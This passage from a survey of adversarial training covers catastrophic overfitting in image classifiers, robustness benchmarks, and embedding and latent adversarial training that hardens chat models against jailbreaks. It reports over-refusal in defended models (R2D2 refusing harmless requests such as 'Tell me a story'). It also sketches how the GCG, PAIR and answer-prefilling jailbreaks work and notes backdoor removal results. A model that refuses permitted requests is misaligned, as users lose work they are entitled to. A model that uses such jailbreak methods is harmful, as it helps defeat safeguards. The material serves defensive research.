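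Pan's explanation for why the average stays robust also has a gap. Pan argues that the drift is random and therefore averages out, but the average position of a random walk drifts too, with about a third of the variance of the walk itself. Delay explains part of the average's resistance. Pan found nine collapsed runs on CIFAR-100 in the benchmark's training records, and the average collapsed in all of them, 1 to 29 epochs later. On CIFAR-10, the average collapsed in four of eleven collapsed runs, 6 to 24 epochs later. It never collapsed during training in the other seven, which delay can explain only if those runs collapsed late in training.

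### Resetting the weights

If the running average of the weights stays robust while the current weights collapse, a program can restore the network from the average. After each epoch, Pan's program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The rule adds no computation because the protocol already measures this accuracy to choose the final network.

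The threshold has to be fairly exact. In runs that didn't collapse, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in every run that did, the first bad epoch put it at least 9.6 points below. On one random seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, which was long enough to damage the average too, and the run ended at 7.9%. When Pan reset the same run at epoch 18 without any detector, it reached 50.0%, so the reset itself made the network recover.

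Pan applies the rule to a new one-step method whose loss resembles that of TRADES. It combines a clean loss with penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none of four collapsed with it. However, the rule triggered resets in only one of those four. Another run had collapsed without the rule but survived with it without any resets, so the rule cannot have saved it. Pan notes that small changes to the program alter its random numbers and therefore which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule cannot catch every failure either, since one collapsed network kept high PGD accuracy on the held-out images while losing its robustness on the test set.

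Resets do little for plain FGSM training, the case in which Pan measured the drift. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.3% with the reset rule, close to the benchmark's 37.3% for averaged weights without resets. Pan's explanation is that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction. The average is still robust in the few hundred batches around the collapse, but after a reset, training pushes the weights the same way again and the average gradually follows. Without the limit of five resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, to an average that was itself getting worse. A persistent push is hard to reconcile with the claim that training exerts almost no force in these directions. The drift in Pan's own method may be random, but the interpolation experiment did not test that method.

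### Where the explanations conflict

Some of these accounts describe the same event in different terms. If the loss rises and then falls along the attack's path, the gradients at the two ends point in different directions, and on some images the full step ends at a lower loss than it started from. Distorted loss, low gradient alignment and abnormal examples therefore tend to appear together. The weight drift account describes how a network gets into that state, and hidden triggers are what it might then use.

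Researchers disagree over whether training gains anything from the collapse. The shortcut and trigger explanations depend on a gain, but Pan finds almost none. FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, and the persistent drift in plain FGSM training also suggests that something attracts the weights.

The accounts also differ on which parts of the network are damaged. When Pan restored the groups of weights that had changed most, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is evidence against a pathway confined to a few layers, but not against one spread across the network.

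The planted features are the strongest causal evidence, because they produce a collapse where none would otherwise occur. Pan's reset at a fixed epoch, the removal of parts of *SORA*'s method, and the penalties of Lin and of Zhao and colleagues are also interventions, but they show what prevents a collapse rather than what starts one. The penalties might work simply by making the network smoother. The interpolation experiment, the overlap between classes, and the early-warning measures show only what accompanies the collapse.

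### One-step methods compared with PGD training

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase and ran them on the same networks for 100 epochs with no extra data. All results below use ε = 8/255. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. Pan's row comes from the weight-drift preprint, which took its baselines from the benchmark without retraining them.

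| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| Pan's method with resets | 79.7% | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
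| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |

NuAT penalises differences between the clean and perturbed scores across a whole batch. LIET removes label information from perturbations, and FGSM-PGI starts each perturbation from the gradients of earlier epochs. FGSM-RS-CS is designed to make training converge more smoothly.

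The benchmark's one-step methods all use weight averaging, so they should be compared with PGD training that also uses it. Averaging adds 6 points to PGD training's result on CIFAR-10. None of the one-step methods beats PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET beats it on Tiny-ImageNet by only 0.11 points. But LIET comes within half a point of it on the other two datasets in less than 40% of the training time. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind on CIFAR-10 and takes just over a quarter of the time. Plain FGSM scores far above zero because averaging and the choice of checkpoint preserve a network from before the collapse.

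The ranking of methods depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats averaged PGD training by 56.0% to 54.2% under PGD with 50 steps, but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. The ranking also depends on the dataset, as NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst of the 21 on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of the same method can also differ widely. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points.

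On CIFAR-10, Pan's method matches averaged PGD training in about half the time. It is ahead by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. No resets occurred on these two harder datasets, so the gains there come from the new loss. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset after comparing AutoAttack results for several settings, which may slightly inflate the method's results. The comparison is also not independent, because Pan is the benchmark's first author and co-developed LIET.

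The gap between one-step and PGD training is larger in *SORA*'s tests, which use a different training setup. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best stable one-step methods reached about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.5% for ten-step PGD training.

### Larger budgets and other networks

The results at 8/255 do not show which method would lead at 16/255. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the error in FGSM's linear estimate relative to the estimated gain. In Lin's experiments, random-start FGSM training at 16/255 collapsed in epoch 9. Scaling up the noise in N-FGSM also has a drawback, since at 16/255 a pixel can change by as much as 48/255 during training, almost a fifth of the range from black to white. Preventing a sudden collapse still leaves the slower problem of robust overfitting, which in PGD training is more severe at 8/255 than at 2/255, as Wei and colleagues point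 out.

The budget at which training collapses also depends on the network and the images. *SORA* reports that a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, did not collapse when trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 21.9%, close to the 22.2% from two-step PGD training but far below what residual networks reach. The same transformer did collapse on PathMNIST, where its accuracy was 82.4% against FGSM and 8.2% against PGD-10.

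## How robust adversarially trained image classifiers are now

The best one-step methods give a ResNet-18 about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on ten-step PGD examples in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also used a much larger network and 300 million computer-generated images, so the number of attack steps explains only part of the gap.

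### What AutoAttack combines

Researchers used to choose the attack, step size and number of steps for testing their own defences, and a poor choice made a defence look more robust than it was. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed test with nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

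Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when the loss stops rising. One of them uses the cross-entropy loss, as ordinary PGD does, but a network can defeat this loss just by producing very large scores. Suppose the scores for four classes are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the first class is correct. The wrong classes together have a probability of about 15%, so the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but the probability of the wrong classes falls to about 10^−87. The computer rounds this to zero, and the gradient vanishes. The other version of PGD therefore lowers a ratio of score differences,

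(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄)),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t is the score of the wrong class the attacker is aiming for, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. If the attacker aims for the second class, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it.

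The variety of attacks in AutoAttack affects measured accuracy. A thousand steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of the 2019 TRADES network only to 56.43%, but RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack. It lists four other published defences at less than 2%.

### Why new defences still need their own attacks

Because AutoAttack is fixed, it may fail against a new defence that another attack could break. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved on each model. In April 2026, these figures changed the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 list.

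MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. The operation replaces feature values close to their average with the average, which is meant to remove small changes that an attacker could exploit. Its output is therefore constant over that range, so the gradient there is zero. Testers got around this by using the real operation in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, the technique that broke thermometer encoding in 2018. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset.

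| Original network | Accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points, but the adapted attack showed a loss. RobustBench has a column that flags unreliable AutoAttack results, but it did not flag MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the old figure of 75.28% and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

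The warning did appear for another defence, which adds a block based on differential equations to a robust network. AutoAttack measured the defence's robust accuracy at 71.28%, but perturbations computed on the original network, whose own robust accuracy was 66.56%, lowered the defence's accuracy to 64.20%.

### The best results and how developers trained for them

The table gives leading results at the standard ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the ImageNet figures in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* and trained the first two ImageNet models listed.

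| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Attack steps in training | Additional images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 10 | 300 million generated |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 10 | 300 million generated |
| CIFAR-10: RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 10 | 50 million generated |
| ImageNet: ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 2, then 3 | about 1.3 billion from the web |
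| ImageNet: ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 2, then 3 | about 1.3 billion from the web |
| ImageNet: Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 3 | none |

The 71.0% for ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion weights, is its developers' own figure from January 2024, and later models may have passed it. ViT-g/14 was not on the RobustBench list that Bunzel analysed, where no ImageNet model had more than 81.5% clean accuracy. AutoAttack is too slow to run on all 50,000 ImageNet test images, so researchers use subsets, and results vary with the images chosen. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L on a random 1,000 images, compared with 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000, though chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

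Robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary model has 99.5%, so the robust ones make about 13 times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the figures are 77.9% and 91.0%. Part of that gap is due to the ordinary models' better architectures and larger training sets. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points.

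None of the leading models used one-step training throughout. On the CIFAR-10 list, GradAlign scores 43.93% and random-start FGSM 43.21%, placing them 80th and 82nd out of 98 defended models. Both are 2020 results from small networks trained without additional data. The much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues is just above them at 44.04%. On ImageNet, *EasyRobust* (2025) compares training recipes for a ResNet-50. Its own recipe beats FGSM training by 8.66 points under AutoAttack and by 9.48 points on clean images.

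One-step attacks can nevertheless do much of the work. Wang and colleagues train in two stages, a long one on shrunken images and a short one on full-size images. They varied the number of attack steps in each stage for ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer, at 4/255:

| Steps in the long stage | Steps in the short stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
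| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Using one step instead of three in the long stage halved its computation without lowering robust accuracy. Training with one step throughout did not collapse either. Its robust accuracy was only 1.9 points lower, and its clean accuracy was higher. But the training budget was small, and Wang and colleagues did not test these versions with AutoAttack. Their default recipe uses one step in the long stage, although they list two for the record models.

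### More data

RobustBench has several results for WideResNet-70-16, which make it possible to follow the effect of data with the architecture held fixed:

| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
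| 50 million generated, newer diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, so the additional photographs probably account for most of the 8.7-point difference. The quality of generated images matters as well as their number. The 2023 network was trained on half as many generated images as the best network from 2021 and was 4.6 points more robust, though other parts of the training had changed too.

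In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why robust classification should need more data. In a simple version of their model, an input has d components, each equal to +1 or −1 plus random noise, and the two classes have opposite signs in every component. If d = 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, a learner can use a single labelled example as the weights w of a linear classifier and almost never be wrong on new inputs, because the score for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950.

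But these weights consist mostly of noise, which raises ‖w‖₁ to about 25,000. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore lower the score by about 12,600, enough to change nearly every label. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and ‖w‖₁ falls to about 11,400. The same attack then lowers the score by only 5,700, too little to change most labels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but the number that any learning algorithm needs for robustness grows at least as fast as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

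### Larger networks and less robust overfitting

Larger networks also help when they have enough data. With the same 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for an 18-layer residual network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 had slightly lower robust accuracy than the smaller ViT-L/16 (54.8% against 55.0%). With a larger set of about 13 million labelled images, ViT-H/14 had higher robust accuracy (60.5% against 58.3%).

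Architecture affects robustness independently of size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) replaces the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutions, and reports 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for one such network with only 28.6 million weights.

Robust overfitting limits what a network can gain from longer training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robustness of a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD rose sharply on test images just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declined steadily. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that stopping near the peak achieves much of the gain previously credited to more elaborate training methods. RobustBench lists their PGD-trained network at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES at 53.08%, though their network is twice as wide as the TRADES network.

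Stopping early avoids the decline but also ends training, while softer labels, weight averaging and data augmentation let it continue for longer. Wei and colleagues cite an increase from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 when a network learns from another network's probabilities as well as from the labels. A more direct solution is to train on generated images. In most of their experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues had enough of these to show the network each image only once, so it could not lower its loss by memorising repeated images.

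### A predicted ceiling near 90%

To find out how far more computation could raise robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match. One of their formulas for the test loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

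where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on image quality, and the researchers fitted all the constants to their training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. It is 0.56 for generated images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect ones.

According to this fit, the best use of additional computation is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate, each about tenfold for a hundredfold increase in computation. The previous record network was too large for its dataset by this standard. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the previous record network.

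The remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, which is the estimated ceiling even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The record network used a little over 10^21 operations. The estimate extrapolates to about a billion times more computation than the data cover, although a different formula gave a similar result.

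Other studies have found a different balance between model size and data. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that ten times as much data lowers attack success by about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by about 13.4%. In its comparison, DINOv2, which was trained without labels on carefully selected images, did better than models trained on much larger, less selective collections. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off after 5.12 billion training samples, but they did not estimate a ceiling.

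### When the attack changes what people see

A perturbation budget is meant to be too small to change an image's true class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the perturbed images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two labellers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear, and in 39% of the 727, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

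The people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed images. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points.

The agreement between the human result and the ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The human result comes from three people, all researchers on the project, and from attacks against one network. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images could therefore rise as networks become more robust. Preliminary results suggest that attacks used in training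 also create invalid images, which would teach the network wrong labels.

Robust networks share some mistakes with people, but they do not always classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently chose different classes, then asked 60 people to pick between the two classes. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matched each person's choice. A more informative comparison used 17 robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

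### Other norms and unfamiliar changes

ℓ∞ training protects a network less well under other norms. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet models trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations under three budgets. The ℓ2 budget of 2 allows an attacker to change four pixel values from black to white, and the ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all changes, allows 75 such changes.

| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
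|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 224-pixel images | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, 224-pixel images | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, 336-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, last trained on 336-pixel images | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Every model loses more than a third of its robust accuracy under the ℓ1 budget. Enlarging the images raised ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1 without retraining, because an attacker has to spread the same total change over more than twice as many pixels. The fair comparison for ViT-g/14 is therefore the third row, which it beats by 14.2 points under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. Scaling up ℓ∞ training thus improved robustness to perturbations not included in training.

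Adversarial training does not penalise mistakes outside its own budget, and the robust MNIST network of 2017 began to fail just beyond ε = 0.3. A rotation can exceed an ℓ∞ budget many times over while leaving the object obvious. Turning a CIFAR-10 image by five degrees moves its corners by about two pixels, which can change a pixel along a sharp edge from nearly black to nearly white. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 excludes such changes, so high accuracy within that budget is little evidence of robustness to rotation. Results for other changes not used in training are mixed. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks handle changes in structure but not in colour.

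### Measured and certified robustness

All these accuracies are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, while certification gives a lower bound. One way to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's label is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least m, and a perturbation can shrink each gap by at most K times its ℓ2 size, then no perturbation smaller than m/K changes the label. RobustBench includes one certified CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The record network has more than twice the measured robust accuracy, but nobody has proved how much of it would survive a better attack. Newer work also tests certified networks with AutoAttack. For example, *LipShiFT*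 (2025) tests a certified transformer at a budget of 36/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the transformer beats two earlier certified designs by 7.48 and 2.18 points but is behind the best certified networks.

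## Adversarial training of language models

Deliberately altered inputs can also fool language models, but FGSM cannot produce those inputs directly. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, but a small step along it almost never ends on another token's embedding. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles. They are 1.41 apart, so a step of length 0.05 covers less than 4% of the distance, and rounding to the nearest token gives back the original text.

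Developers can search for harmful token sequences, which is slow, or perturb the embeddings or the hidden activations of later layers, which needs only gradients. Anyone could submit a perturbed image that falls within a pixel budget, but a perturbed embedding within its budget usually doesn't correspond to any text. Resistance to embedding attacks therefore protects against typed prompts only if it carries over to real text.

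### One-step perturbations for text classification, 2016

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided this problem by not aiming at security. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a document into one long vector s and perturbed it by

r = −ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s).

The loss is −log p, so this is the one-step attack for an ℓ2 budget. A single budget ε covers the whole document. The researchers added the loss on s + r to the ordinary loss. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, so the network could not make the perturbation insignificant by learning larger embeddings.

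Adversarial training lowered the error in classifying 25,000 test film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative from 7.39% to 6.21%, a reduction of about 295 mistakes. Random noise of comparable size lowered it only to 7.20%. Virtual adversarial training, which can also use unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%. But on a smaller set of short film reviews, the virtual method raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. The researchers suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on the few labelled sentences.

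Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. The researchers had first pretrained the network as a language model on the reviews, which placed "good" and "bad" close together because they fit into the same sentences. "Bad" was the third-nearest word to "good" before adversarial training and the 19th-nearest after it. A small move that turned "good" into "bad" would reverse the meaning of a review, and adversarial training penalises small moves that do this.

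Miyato and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer. They did not test multi-step attacks, so their results do not show whether one-step training on text leads to catastrophic overfitting.

### Training chat models to keep refusing

Security became the aim once developers had trained chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known automated attack, looks for jailbreaks by searching for tokens to append to a request. R2D2, a training method from 2024, runs GCG during training, which takes 2,570 forward and backward passes each time it updates an adversarial example.

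Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, or 20 passes. The attack makes a chosen harmful answer more likely, and it may move each token's embedding by 5% to 30% of the typical embedding length, depending on the model. Their first method, CAT, then lowers

−½ log p(safe answer | x + δ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | x′),

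where x is a harmful request, δ the perturbation and x′ an ordinary request. The last term preserves helpfulness. Without it, a model could lower the loss by refusing everything. It plays the part of the clean loss in the objective of 2014, but on different prompts from the adversarial loss. The older form also survives, for instance in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which trains the small language model GPT-2 on a weighted mixture of clean and ten-step adversarial losses.

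The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model that is not under attack. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the rise in the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, relative to that copy. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training pushes the odds of the safe answer towards about 7.4 times their original value. Any further increase raises the loss, which keeps the model close to the original.

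Training took 234,000 passes in total for CAT and about 553,000 for CAPO, compared with 166 million for R2D2. Part of this gap arises because R2D2 trained for longer on larger batches, so comparing passes per adversarial example is fairer. By that measure, the embedding attack needs about 128 times fewer passes than R2D2's attack.

In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench is a rating of conversations out of ten. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 innocent requests, worded like the harmful ones, that the model did not refuse. The last two columns give the success rates of the GCG and PAIR attacks. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

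| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
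| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

(The paper's results table labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO, but its text and its list of settings describe CAT.)

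GCG became much less successful against every model, but PAIR still worked on 40% of requests against Phi-3-Mini after CAT, and on 77.5% against Mistral. Each rate comes from only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but without an attack lowered GCG's success on Gemma by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations account for the improvement.

MMLU understates the loss of usefulness. MT-Bench ratings fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and R2D2 has the best MMLU score of the Zephyr models even though it refuses requests such as "Tell me a story". The standard MMLU test omits the chat formatting around a user's message, and over-refusal appears mainly when that formatting is present. With chat formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, so training on embedding attacks reduces over-refusal but does not eliminate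 it.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a later layer instead of the embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped that this would uncover failures that developers had not foreseen. Later layers represent more abstract concepts, so an attack there may be able to activate a harmful behaviour without finding the prompt that triggers it.

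They used an untargeted PGD attack on layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat, which raised the loss on desirable text without aiming at any particular harmful output. Their loss has no separate term for helpfulness because this stage trained only on desirable text and applied the perturbation to that text. Each attack step can skip the layers below the perturbed one, so it needs slightly less computation than a step on the embeddings.

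On one dataset, latent training made the model forget undesirable text with less damage to desirable text than embedding training did, and on another the two were about equal. Latent training removed planted backdoors better on one dataset and worse on the other, and some runs of both methods strengthened the backdoors. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. For each harmful request, PGD looks for perturbations that make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. It perturbs four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and only at the prompt's positions. The weight update then makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The paper doesn't state the number of PGD steps, but training took nine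 times as many passes as refusal training without an attack, compared with 6,558 times as many for R2D2.

To preserve helpfulness, the researchers either trained on ordinary conversations as well or penalised the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on them. The penalty generally worked better, possibly because it does not force a capable model to imitate answers worse than its own. They used it for Llama-3-8B:

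| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the reduction in the last two rows, though it made PAIR more successful. The final column combines embedding and latent attacks, so it does not show how much the hidden layers contributed. An untargeted version did much worse against GCG and against attacks that supply the start of the answer.

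The absolute success rates depend heavily on the program that judges whether an answer is harmful. PAIR succeeded against the original model 8.9% of the time with the judge used in the table and 54.0% of the time with another widely used judge. The ranking of the training methods was similar under both. Sheshadri and colleagues report that people testing the defended model by hand still found prompts in ordinary language that worked.

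### Does the robustness carry over to other attacks?

The jailbreaks in both tables already differ from the training attacks, since they consist of real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but they tested variants of a single model, Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four. In another test, a published jailbreak called the simple adaptive attack succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. But the researchers ran the attack with its published settings and did not redesign it to target these defences. Attacks redesigned in this way broke many image defences in 2018.

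*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for the transfer. In its simplified model, an embedding matrix W turns each input x into Wx. Changing the input by d moves the embedding by Wd, whose length is at most the largest singular value of W times the length of d. If that value is 2, training on embedding perturbations of up to 0.1 covers all input changes of up to 0.05. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training budget grows. The bound is low when the singular values are neither too large nor too small, so they add a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. They report a better balance of robustness and usefulness across six models and six jailbreaks.

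The proof covers linear transformers that solve regression problems with continuous inputs. It therefore doesn't address the gaps between discrete tokens, which are the main reason to doubt that the robustness would transfer at all.

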